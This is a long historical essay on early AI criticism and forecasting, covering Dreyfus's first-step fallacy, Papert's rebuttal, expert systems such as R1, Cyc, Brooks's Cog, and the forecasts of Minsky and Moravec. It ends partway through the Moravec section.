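Dreyfus then divided intelligent activity into four areas. Two suited digital computers: rote association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal systems, such as noughts and crosses or elementary logic. He expected only limited success in complex formal systems, such as chess, and considered everyday activities with no fixed rules, such as understanding language or guessing riddles, out of reach. The early successes had come from the two easy areas, so they were no evidence about the other two. Treating them as evidence is the first-step fallacy, which is why he compared AI researchers to the alchemists, whose real success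 with quicksilver kept them looking for gold for several hundred years.

Dreyfus did not think the money had been wasted, provided that researchers learned from the failures. In the short run, he recommended that people and machines work together. He wrote that a chess player who found the interesting part of the board himself and let a machine count out the alternatives would be a formidable opponent.

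### From hype to a barrier

Dreyfus used the common-sense problem to extend this criticism into a claim that progress would stop. Bar-Hillel had argued that a translation program would need a universal encyclopedia to know which kind of pen can hold a toy box. Dreyfus added that even if someone could store all the facts, neither a person nor a machine could search through them to understand a sentence.

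Dreyfus used the example of betting on a horse race. With only the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, a program might do better than the average tipster. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. The program would never finish if it examined every fact that might matter, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the one that decides the race. Checking some of the excluded facts at random doesn't help, because the program would first need a list of them.

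One remedy is a second program that decides which facts are relevant. But that program has the same problem, so it needs a third. Dreyfus thought the series could end only when a programmer decided which facts were relevant. People avoid this regress because they have needs, often vague ones, and find out what matters as they try to satisfy them.

Another difficulty, even in chess, is defining when a piece is in danger. A programmer has to consider whether the piece has defenders, whether capturing it would reveal a check, and who is ahead. A precise account of some of these factors will in turn mention pieces in danger. Dreyfus concluded that a careful definition would be circular, while a crude one would produce crude play.

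Dreyfus argued that a list of everything common sense covers would have no end, and that people don't find what is relevant by searching such a list. If he was right, more staff, money and memory would not bring programs closer to common sense, and a program could keep improving at closed problems without making progress on open ones.

### The four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus blamed AI researchers' confidence on a single assumption, that all thinking consists of simple, definite steps. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he divided that assumption into four.

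The biological assumption is that the brain processes information with something like the on/off switches of a digital computer. Dreyfus replied that this relied on outdated physiology. He had already cited research in 1965 on the synapse, the junction between nerve cells, which adds up incoming signals of different strengths before the next cell fires. The synapse resembled a switch less than it did an analogue device, which works with continuously varying quantities. This objection weakens the analogy between brains and computers, but it can't settle what computers can do, because a program may reach the same result by other means.

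The psychological assumption concerns the mind rather than the brain. *Existential phenomenology and cognitive science* describes it as the belief that the mind works like a digital computer, manipulating symbols. Here Dreyfus relied mainly on Newell and Simon's own data. Their program explained one person's behaviour, with five exceptions. Where it took steps the person had not reported, they supposed he had taken them unconsciously. That was a reasonable working hypothesis, but they could not count the result as evidence for it.

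The epistemological assumption is that someone can write rules that reproduce what people do, even if people don't follow rules themselves. Dreyfus objected that a rule can describe a skill without producing it. A physicist can state how sharply a cyclist must turn at a given speed to stay upright, but the cyclist doesn't consult the formula. In 1965 he had made the same point about a chemical solution settling into equilibrium. A computer can solve the equations for the process, but the chemicals reach equilibrium without solving them. He also argued that rules for using language would need further rules about when to apply them.

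Finally, the ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate, definite facts that a program can take in one at a time. Minsky had estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and a million for very great intelligence. Dreyfus thought the number didn't matter, because which facts are relevant depends on the situation, and anyone who tries to describe the situation as a set of facts must again decide which ones are relevant. This is the common-sense problem in its most general form, and Dreyfus's forecast depends on it more than on his objections to the other three assumptions.

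In a chapter on the body's role in intelligent behaviour, Dreyfus complained that AI researchers had followed a tradition from Plato to Descartes that saw the body as an obstacle to intelligence. He believed instead that people know what is relevant because they have bodies and needs and are already doing something in the world.

### Papert's reply

Papert (1968) gave the fullest answer from an AI researcher, before the book came out. His draft MIT memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, replied to the RAND paper and two shorter papers from 1967. Papert said he didn't care whether Dreyfus thought machines would play chess, and objected to the quality of Dreyfus's arguments.

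Some of Papert's corrections are plainly right. Dreyfus had accused Simon of announcing in 1962 a program for "highly creative" chess endgames, and of giving the impression that a machine champion was almost ready. Papert explained that the "program" in Simon's article was a set of rules for people to follow, and that the positions came from the middle game. Simon had also said in four places that the attacker must keep giving check, which was the main restriction. Four months later Simon and his colleagues themselves published the judgement, "mediocre", that Dreyfus quoted against the field. Dreyfus had also cut short Wiener's remark, leaving out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when chess machines go wrong, they "go very wrong and commit absurdities". These corrections undermine the charge of dishonesty, but they don't show that the programs of 1965 were stronger than Dreyfus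 claimed.

Papert also found technical mistakes in Dreyfus's argument. To explain why checkers was easier than chess, Dreyfus had written that a program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven, which gives 7²⁰, or about 80,000 trillion, sequences of twenty moves. A computer that examined a million sequences every second would need about 2,500 years to choose one move. The two games therefore differed in degree, although Dreyfus had presented the difference as one of kind.

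The most important objection concerns what Papert called the "unthinkable fallacy": Dreyfus could not imagine how a program would do something, and concluded that no program could. Dreyfus had argued, for example, that every word in a sentence depends on its context, which consists of other words, so a machine would have to settle the meaning of each before it could settle any. Papert compared this with a pair of equations:

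x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Each unknown's value depends on the other's, but adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x = 100 and y = 1. Mutual dependence does not by itself make a problem unsolvable. Dreyfus had also claimed that a machine would be immune to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Papert replied that some existing programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction.

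Papert also gave examples of programs that used context. Daniel Bobrow's program solved algebra problems stated in English by treating each story as a description of an equation. Adolfo Guzman's program divided a line drawing into solid objects by combining clues that were ambiguous on their own. Both are good counterexamples to the claim that programs cannot use context. But algebra stories and line drawings leave out nearly everything that made the racecourse difficult, so they were weak evidence that the same methods would extend to ordinary life. Papert said he was not citing the programs to impress anyone with their intelligence, and he agreed that ambiguity was a serious problem for programs that dealt with speech, vision or text.

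Papert answered the horse race example by pointing out that people also overlook decisive facts, so nobody would be intelligent if "intelligence" meant never missing what matters. He argued that Dreyfus had shown at most that a machine would sometimes fail where some person succeeded, which is also true of any human being.

### "Success and subsequent stagnation"

Dreyfus's claim that the field had stagnated depended on which work he had read. Papert noted that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from a 1963 anthology of the field's earliest work. A survey of physics could leave out the last ten years without much harm, but AI was little more than ten years old.

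Papert also thought that outsiders mistake maturity for stagnation. The first aviation pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes. Their successors included metallurgists and mathematicians who could not have built one, yet nobody concluded that aviation had stopped. AI researchers had similarly moved from building complete programs to studying particular problems. Dreyfus had complained in one of the 1967 papers that MIT's robot took minutes to pick up a block. According to Papert, the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to change, and they cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's paper was in press.

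Papert's third point was that the experiments Dreyfus treated as failures were small. They had taken less programming effort than creating a new programming language, and had run on tiny machines. Dreyfus never asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. Papert expected intelligence to require a lot of knowledge, and therefore a large system, so he thought the failure of small systems proved very little.

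However, the aviation comparison assumes that AI's general approach worked, which was in dispute. Aeroplanes were already flying when the metallurgists arrived, but no AI program of 1968 had achieved comparable success with ordinary language or common sense. Papert showed that Dreyfus had not established a barrier, but he neither showed nor claimed that the existing methods would reach human-level AI.

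### What Dreyfus said about chess

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, Greenblatt's chess program, which Bar-Hillel also tried. The Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* explains that Greenblatt, an accomplished player, had started from an earlier student program and added fifty heuristics based on his own knowledge of chess. The resulting program played far better than its predecessors. Papert wrote that he had arranged the match, but Greenblatt recalls on the Chessprogramming wiki that a colleague, Jerry Sussman, brought Dreyfus over and suggested a friendly game.

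SIGART's newsletter reprinted the game with only a phrase from Dreyfus's paper as comment: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction.

Dreyfus's 1965 paper reports that one chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. A popular version of the story makes him look worse by having him assert that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, a claim the paper does not contain. That version appears in *MacHack Attack*, an article on Chess.com, and in much the same form on CASTAC, an anthropology blog.

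Dreyfus's defence was accurate in that the sentence describes the programs of the day, but the description itself was doubtful. According to the Computer History Museum, the student program that Greenblatt improved could already beat amateurs by 1962, and Dreyfus did not discuss it. He also made predictions about chess elsewhere in the paper. He wrote that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not, and that significant developments in complex formal systems would have to await an entirely different sort of computer. He allowed that for chess the first limit was only practical, since a machine could in principle calculate everything.

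Mac Hack ran on an ordinary digital computer. Its one win against Dreyfus proved little about its strength, since Greenblatt didn't think Dreyfus was a particularly good player, but Papert reported that it also played creditable tournament chess. Papert argued that if Mac Hack was a significant development, Dreyfus's forecast was already wrong. If it was not significant because it fell short of the world championship, then the barrier lay beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, so Dreyfus's defenders could no longer say that computers fell short of that level.

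### Later verdicts

Dreyfus's reputation has improved with time. The reviewer of his 1972 book in the New York Review of Books already agreed that small early successes had made researchers overconfident. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh find his accuracy more impressive because they regard him as an outsider with no particular expertise in AI. They credit him with seeing that the optimism of 1965 would fade and why ambiguity would be so difficult for computers. They think his main error was pushing his predictions to extremes, above all when he suggested that the boundary might be near.

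Muehlhauser reached a similar view in 2016 and judged the 1965 critique largely right about the methods of its day. Pamela McCorduck is much less favourable in *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field. She thought Dreyfus was so derisive that he alienated the people he might have enlightened. His manner may explain why researchers learned little from him, but Papert's list of errors is a more serious reason to doubt him, because it shows that he was sometimes right about the outcome without understanding the programs.

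The verdicts differ less once his claims about rule-based programs are separated from his claims about all digital computers.

| Claim | What it covers | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Early successes with rules and search will not extend to everyday language | Rule-based programs | Right: the systems that now handle everyday language learn from data |
| Nobody can write down all the facts and rules that common sense requires | Rule-based programs | Nobody has, though that is not proof that nobody could |
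| Chess programs will make little progress without a human sense of where to look | Programs that search | Wrong |
| Everyday language and varied patterns require a different kind of machine | All digital computers | Wrong |

Dreyfus had conceded a possible exception to the last claim. In 1965 he accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain. Such a computer would calculate the behaviour of the brain's parts instead of applying rules about words or chess pieces. He dismissed the idea as impractical because nobody knew the equations, and solving even the simplest would take far too long. A neural network is much cruder than a simulated brain, but it also needs no rules about words or chess pieces.

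### Neural networks and language models

By 1988 neural networks had returned to favour. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, the Dreyfus brothers described symbolic AI and neural networks as two opposed visions that went back to the 1950s. They thought researchers had given up on networks too early, and that a network could acquire a skill without anyone first finding a theory of it. Most of the objections from 1965 and 1972 therefore didn't apply to neural networks.

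Their new doubt was about generalisation. A network has to respond correctly to cases it has never seen, and there is always more than one way to extend a set of examples. A network trained on red apples and green pears may learn to sort fruit by colour, and then call a green apple a pear. People share a sense of which similarities matter. Dreyfus and Dreyfus suspected that a network which learned from its own experience would share that sense only if it had needs, emotions and a body like ours. If so, neural networks were still very far from generalising as people do.

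Large language models are the hardest test for all these arguments. They run on digital computers, and they routinely recognise that the box in Bar-Hillel's story is in a playpen. They also answer riddles, which Dreyfus had listed among the activities for which no kind of program was suitable. His claim has failed as a forecast of what digital machines could do.

His explanation of why the early programs failed has lasted better. In a language model, every word in a passage can affect how the model processes the others, and the model does not look through a list of facts to decide which are relevant. This looks more like the implicit use of context that Dreyfus described in people than like the General Problem Solver, although the resemblance doesn't show that the model and the brain work in the same way. Language models also show that a program could solve the problem of mutual dependence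 between words, as Papert had said.

The argument about the body is harder to judge. Language models have no bodies or needs, yet they respond appropriately to a wide range of requests. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that the models learned what is relevant from people, who wrote the training text and corrected the models' answers in later training. On this view, the models should do worst where human writing gives little guidance, such as in unfamiliar physical situations. Researchers can test this prediction, but it is much narrower than the one Dreyfus made in 1965. Mitchell made a version of the argument in 2021, when she listed the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the field's fallacies.

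People still take sides in this dispute. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* sides with Papert and reports that he found the arguments of Dreyfus and later critics "not only wrong, but bad for humanity". Language models support Papert on the question of size, since they needed much larger computers and far more knowledge than any program of the 1960s had. But in the same memo Papert also dismissed the "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected machines that organised themselves. A language model starts with random connection strengths and gets most of its ability from training, so Papert had rejected something close to the method that eventually worked.

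## Did expert systems, Cyc and Cog repeat the mistake?

In 2012, Dreyfus described the history of AI as a series of first-step fallacies, citing works by the people behind three later projects. Edward Feigenbaum promoted expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow field. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, tried to write down common sense by hand in a system called Cyc. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, moved from insect-like machines to a humanoid robot called Cog.

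Expert systems, Cyc and Cog all fell short of what their supporters expected. They are examples of the first-step fallacy only if someone also took an early success as a step towards general intelligence.

### How R1 worked

The most famous expert system was R1, later called XCON, at the Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital's customers could combine parts in many ways, so someone had to turn each order into a complete list of components that would work together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1 to do this, and its first release had 480 rules.

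An expert system keeps its rules separate from its inference engine, the general program that applies them. In outline, the engine of a system like R1 repeats four steps:

1. Compare the conditions of the rules with the known facts about the order.
2. Choose a rule whose conditions all hold.
3. Carry out its action, which adds or changes a fact.
4. Start again, and stop when no rule applies.

Suppose an order includes three disk drives and a cabinet with room for two. One rule adds a second cabinet for the third drive. The new cabinet triggers another rule, which adds a power supply, and so on until the list is complete.

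According to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, "knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, drafted rules from their answers and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules that had led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Feigenbaum claimed that a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match the decisions of a skilled professional. Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, was some evidence for this. It had about 600 rules, and *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) reports that it performed as well as experts and significantly better than junior doctors.

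Digital said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Toosi and colleagues describe the $40 million as extra revenue, but Haigh and Russell and Norvig's textbook describe it as savings. Other companies followed. Russell and Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes, report that the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988 and another 500 in development, and was saving an estimated $10 million a year.

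### Why the rules were hard to extend

*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) lists the weaknesses that users discovered in expert systems. The systems were brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. They also lacked common sense, could not learn, and handled incomplete or uncertain information badly. For example, a program with excellent rules about bacteria might recommend an antibiotic for a dead patient, because no specialist would think to mention that dead patients don't need treatment.

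Adding rules can fix particular mistakes, but each new rule may conflict with an old one, and 480 rules make 114,960 possible pairs. Most pairs never interact, but someone has to find the ones that do, and has to revise the rules whenever the products change. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

Digital could afford its R1 specialists. If each of the roughly 60 cost the company $100,000 a year, the total would have been about $6 million, far less than the savings it claimed. DuPont's figures imply a benefit of only $100,000 a year per system, which the cost of one full-time specialist could have cancelled out. R1 was therefore a poor guide to what a typical company would gain from an expert system.

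Some systems saved little even when they worked. Senator points out that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that diagnosed perfectly would not have made doctors much more productive.

### The Fifth Generation and the race with Japan

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could address in ordinary language. Toosi and colleagues put its budget at more than $1.3 billion. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* presented the plan as a major economic threat to the United States. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake American computing, as it had American television and motorcycle manufacturing, unless the US government invested heavily in expert systems. He wanted "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future".

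That was a very large claim to base on programs with a few hundred rules each. But it was mainly about which country would lead an industry, and it could have been true even if no machine ever approached human-level intelligence.

Governments believed these claims enough to fund research. Britain launched the Alvey programme and Europe set up the ESPRIT research initiative, while American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (formerly ARPA), began its Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military applications, with self-driving vehicles as a test case. According to Haigh, the initiative assumed that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once the hardware improved. This assumption came closer to the first-step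 fallacy than the sales talk about expert systems did, because it treated computing power as the only remaining obstacle.

The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s. It had built parallel computers for logical inference, but not the intelligent machines its rivals had feared.

### The researchers who warned of a winter

AI researchers discussed the danger publicly while the boom was still growing. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 meeting in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel by describing "deep unease" among researchers with more than about four years in the field, and sketched a worst case for 1989. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles failed to roll. The Fifth Generation would come to nothing, every start-up would fail and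 large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get funding for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott didn't think this was very likely, but he said some people were already calling it the "AI Winter".

Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. Ten years earlier a colleague had told him he was promising too much, and he had answered that he thought he could do it all in ten years. He now admitted that he hadn't, and might not manage it in fifty. He also told the audience about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies and believed that these systems contained everything a person knows. When Schank replied that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer insisted that this was what expert systems were.

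B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University described the first-step fallacy without naming it. He said people saw a few systems and extrapolated that all it took was more of the same: "Let's run 30,000 rules." He expected an "AI dusk" rather than an AI winter.

John McDermott, the creator of R1, doubted that disappointment would make the field lose its funding. The customers he met were cautious, and he was often more ambitious than they were about what a program could do for them. If a system was useful but worse than they had hoped, he expected them to become better informed and carry on. An audience member then asked for examples of successful systems other than R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". McDermott named several, but he couldn't say how much money those outside Digital were saving.

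Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, predicted a shake-out among the companies but thought government funding would hold and probably grow. DARPA had cut back its research on speech understanding in the late 1970s, and he put the chances of that happening again at "nil".

### What collapsed

At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, and it later redirected its computing research towards high-performance numerical work. The market for expert-system software also shrank. Start-ups had sold "shells", which were inference engines without rules. Senator explains that customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their field, because acquiring that knowledge was the main expense. Other firms had built costly workstations for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. General-purpose machines from companies such as Sun had many more customers and soon overtook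 the Lisp machines.

Haigh writes that by the end of the decade events were unfolding just as Drew McDermott had described, which is broadly right but overstates how complete the collapse was. Two of the best-known expert-system companies, Carnegie Group and Inference Corporation, survived until other firms bought them in 1998 and 1999. Speech recognition progressed well under Strategic Computing, and DARPA's funding for self-driving vehicles supported work at Carnegie Mellon that was important to later vehicles. In South Korea, funding for AI rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

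The causes were mixed as well. Federal budget cuts under President Reagan hurt Strategic Computing, and cheaper workstations would have damaged the makers of Lisp machines even if expert systems had worked perfectly.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began with bold and disputed ideas, produced impressive prototypes and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. The database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses. The rule-based processing used in expert systems survived partly as a feature of Oracle's product.

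### Was the boom about human-level AI?

Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful, narrow products rather than human-level AI, though he called the evidence mixed. A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but most of it described how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. In 1984 the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, and predicted that the uses in which they improved on human experts would be "very specialized and very few".

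The collection of forecasts he examined also supports this. It has only three published individual predictions of human-level AI, or something like it, between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated from computing power, and none relied on expert systems. This evidence is modest, because the searchers may have missed forecasts, and entrepreneurs seeking investment had more reason to talk about products than about the distant future of AI.

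Dreyfus's description of Feigenbaum supports Muehlhauser's reading. In *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, Dreyfus (1998) said that Feigenbaum was famous for proposing that researchers stop trying to capture general intelligence and concentrate on knowledge engineering. If Feigenbaum had set that goal aside, he can't be accused of thinking that each sale brought it closer.

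Most of the expert-systems boom was therefore an ordinary commercial disappointment. Companies saw what R1 had done for Digital and overestimated what similar programs would do for them. The property developer confused expert systems with a complete human mind, and perhaps some investors did too, but many of the researchers who built such systems did not.

### Cyc and the ten million rules

Cyc is a harder case, because Lenat was aiming at general intelligence. His early programs looked for new ideas by applying heuristics. One explored mathematics, and another, Eurisko, won tournaments by finding unconventional tactics. Both made promising discoveries but stopped making progress once they had exhausted the heuristics they started with. Lenat concluded that a program needs broad common sense before it can keep learning.

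In 1983 Lenat met other leading researchers at Stanford, including Minsky, Newell and McCarthy, and their rough estimate was that encoding common sense would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years. He started Cyc at MCC the following year. His staff entered the facts that specialists never mention because everybody knows them. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) gives two examples: people who die stay dead, and you can't pick something up unless you are near it.

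Cyc reasons with formal logic. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), which Lenat co-wrote, illustrates the method with the question of whether you love your daughters. Cyc first assumes that you don't. This contradicts what it already has, that your daughters are your children and that you love your children. The answer is therefore yes, and the steps show why. The paper also acknowledges that most everyday rules are only usually true, so long chains of reasoning can go wrong. If each of 20 independent steps holds 95% of the time, all 20 will hold only about 36% of the time.

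Lenat expected staff to enter knowledge by hand only until they had primed what he called the "knowledge pump". Cyc would then learn by reading and running its own experiments. IQ.HSE's *Machines with Common Sense* quotes his estimate of the size of the task: "Intelligence is ten million rules." The later figures in the table come mainly from an essay by Yuxi Liu, quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025).

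| | Lenat's expectation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | About 2,000 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Size | 10 million rules | About 30 million assertions |
| Result | Cyc learns the rest for itself | No public evidence that it can |

A "rule" and an "assertion" may not be the same unit, so the second row is only a rough comparison. But the project received the amount of work Lenat had asked for and did not produce the expected result. An estimate in person-years also sets no deadline, since 2,000 person-years could mean 20 years for 100 people or 40 years for 50. According to Liu, Lenat repeatedly predicted that a breakthrough was imminent.

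Cyc's cost is less certain. Liu puts it at $200 million, while Haigh writes that Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC. Haigh's figures may describe the whole MCC consortium, because 400 people working for the ten years or so that Cyc spent there would come to 4,000 person-years, twice Liu's total for the project's first four decades.

Judgements of Cyc depend on what each critic hoped it would do. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that its developers said it was finally ready for commercial work. By 2019 it had more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, but *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* still found something critical missing, because Cyc had not led to a complete system that pursued goals in the world. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, places it somewhere between success and failure,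 and notes that very few AI companies have lasted 40 years. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a magnificent experiment that showed the need to go beyond logic, though he never managed to use it himself. Liu, in *Cyc*, concludes that it failed and that the company's secrecy made matters worse. That secrecy is also a reason for caution, since outsiders could not test the system thoroughly.

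Dreyfus thought the plan behind Cyc was wrong in principle. *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (Dreyfus, 2007) returned to his old objection about relevance. One version is the frame problem, which is how a program can work out which of its stored facts still hold when something in the world changes. Minsky had proposed grouping facts into "frames" for typical situations, such as a birthday party, and Dreyfus saw Cyc as a continuation of that idea. He objected that this led to the same regress as his horse-race example, because the program would need a further frame to recognise which situation it was in. In his 1998 lecture he added that everyday rules have endless exceptions. For example, a child who already has a toy usually doesn't want a second one like it, but this isn't true of marbles or cookies, unless the child already has too many marbles.

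Cyc did not fit the definition of the fallacy well, at least at first. Lenat was responding to programs that had stalled, and he had identified the same obstacle as Dreyfus. His mistake was to assume that a known amount of hand-written knowledge would remove it. Anyone who later treated the growing count of assertions as a measure of how close Cyc was to learning for itself did commit the fallacy. Large language models have since learned a great deal from text without a hand-built store of common sense, so Lenat was also wrong that such a store had to come first.

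### From insects to a humanoid

Brooks had a more radical answer to the frame problem. In 1986 he criticised robots that planned their movements with an internal model of the world, because the model went out of date as soon as something moved. His own robots repeatedly read their sensors instead. He thought perception and movement were the necessary basis for higher intelligence, and proposed to begin with simple animals. I. J. Good had made a similar argument from evolution in 1962, starting with a lizard.

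Dreyfus called this an important advance, but he objected that the robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings, as ants do. They did not learn, and they could not cope when something's significance changed with context. He thought they had avoided the frame problem without solving it.

Brooks then moved straight to a humanoid robot, Cog. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who joined the project, wrote in 1994 that Cog's talents would include speech, handling objects with the help of its eyes, and "self-protective, self-regulatory and self-exploring activities". Dreyfus reported that by 2007 Cog had achieved none of its goals and was in a museum. Dennett told him that the team had been making progress on all the goals, though more slowly than expected, and blamed a shortage of graduate students.

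Dreyfus replied that the students would not have left if there had been real progress. That is a weak argument, since students also leave because they graduate or the money runs out. His better point is that Dennett, in his answer, assumed human intelligence is on a continuum with insect intelligence, so that any addition to an insect-like robot counts as a step towards a person. Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and of the three projects Cog fits the definition best. It had a real early success, but there was little evidence that the same approach would reach its far more ambitious goal.

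The same paper also discusses Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice. Dreyfus thought it had much the same limitation as Brooks's robots, because its designers had fixed in advance everything that could matter in the game. He called it a dead end, but did not accuse Agre of the fallacy, because Agre had never claimed to be making progress towards building a human being.

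Brooks had doubts while Cog was still under way. In his 1997 paper *From Earwigs to Humans*, he wrote that "perhaps at this point we simply do not get it", and that building systems as robust as living things might require a fundamental change in thinking. He had made a much more modest forecast in a 1980s paper, which suggested that his approach could lead to robot vacuum cleaners. Brooks has since published a referee's report that dismissed the paper as an "extended, wandering complaint" with no scientific content. In 2002 iRobot, a company he had co-founded, began selling the Roomba.

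## What did Minsky, Moravec and Hofstadter forecast in the 1980s, and were they right?

Brooks (1988) argued in *AI: Great Expectations*, a column for the trade magazine *Manufacturing Engineering*, that limited demonstrations tend to raise hopes for AI that look unwarranted in hindsight. He gave two old predictions as examples. When he republished the column with a commentary in 2025, he admitted that both predictions had come to look more accurate since 1988.

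The older one came from Edmund Berkeley's 1949 book *Giant Brains*. Berkeley marvelled that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, could do 500 multiplications of ten-digit numbers a second, and he envisaged machines that would act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Brooks now accepts that machines can do the first two jobs. He estimates that a ten-cent microprocessor multiplies about 100,000 times faster than the large computers of 1949, and that the machines that take dictation and translate are a million times faster again, at roughly 50 trillion multiplications a second. Berkeley could not have known whether or when such machines would exist. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, came sixteen years later.

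Brooks's other example was a "distinguished Stanford professor" who, he had written, predicted in 1962 that programming would be obsolete by 1963 because people would converse with neural networks in English. The professor was Bernard Widrow, and in 2025 Brooks went back to the paper he thought he must have had in mind. Widrow had connected six artificial neurons, with a total of 102 adjustable weights, to an IBM computer. The device learned to tell complicated patterns apart even though faulty soldering and other defects had stopped a quarter of the weights from adapting. Widrow planned to have 1,500 weights within a year. He then described a future computer that "is taught rather than programmed to solve problems", by people and "with the language of men, not with machine language". That passage doesn't mention English or give a date for the end of programming. Brooks admitted that he had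 overstated Widrow's claims when he accused Widrow of exaggerating.

He still thinks both predictions were unwarranted at the time, though "directionally right". Widrow's idea needed decades of research by thousands of people, and more than a billion times as many weights as he was planning.

In his column, Brooks also doubted that there was a single key to intelligence, and predicted that researchers would unlock a vast collection of simpler processes one by one. Large language models are some evidence against this view, since one training method produces systems that translate, summarise and write programs. They don't refute it, because Brooks was writing about truly intelligent machines and never claimed that one method could not cover several tasks.

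### Minsky's four to 400 years

By the 1980s AI researchers had learned to be careful with dates. Playboy's *The Mind of A New Machine* (1984) told a mass audience that the young science had spent a lot of time living down its excesses, and gave the 1957 forecast about computer music as an example. Specialists had become cautious earlier. In the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, as reported by Muehlhauser, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that, so nearly three quarters did not expect it before 1992.

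Minsky's best-documented statement about timing from the 1980s is the "four to 400 years" he borrowed from McCarthy in 1981. Counted from that year, the range runs from 1985 to 2381, so the forecast can't be shown to be too optimistic until 2381.

In 1977 McCarthy had given a reason for such a wide range. He said the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and he thought the conceptual breakthroughs had to come first. Nobody can schedule those the way a government can schedule a large project. A year later he reportedly gave the same range of five to 500 years for domestic robots.

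Such a range can still be somewhat informative. Someone who thought the machine was as likely to take 4 to 40 years as 40 to 400 would be giving it a 50% chance of arriving before 2021, which is not a pessimistic forecast. But there is no sign that either man had worked out anything so definite, and Minsky seems to have used the remark to avoid giving a date.

His other statements from these years are about methods. In 1984 he complained that expert systems used twenty-year-old techniques, so he did not regard their commercial success as a scientific advance. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he described the mind as many simple agents, none intelligent by itself. When he and Papert reissued their book on perceptrons in 1988, they argued that neural network research had been slow because newcomers kept repeating old mistakes.

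Minsky made his firm forecast that a generation would be enough in 1967, and it failed, but none of this shows that he was optimistic about dates in the 1980s. He was more clearly wrong about method, because neural networks proved the more productive approach.

### How Moravec got from the retina to a date

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was much more willing to give dates. His calculation, published in *Mind Children* (1988), grew out of his work on the Stanford Cart, a camera mounted on bicycle wheels that he had taken over as McCarthy's doctoral student at Stanford. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of his career and a recent interview, the cart stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while a computer processed the camera's images, then rolled forward one metre and stopped again. At 15 minutes per metre, it would need five hours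 to cross a 20-metre room.

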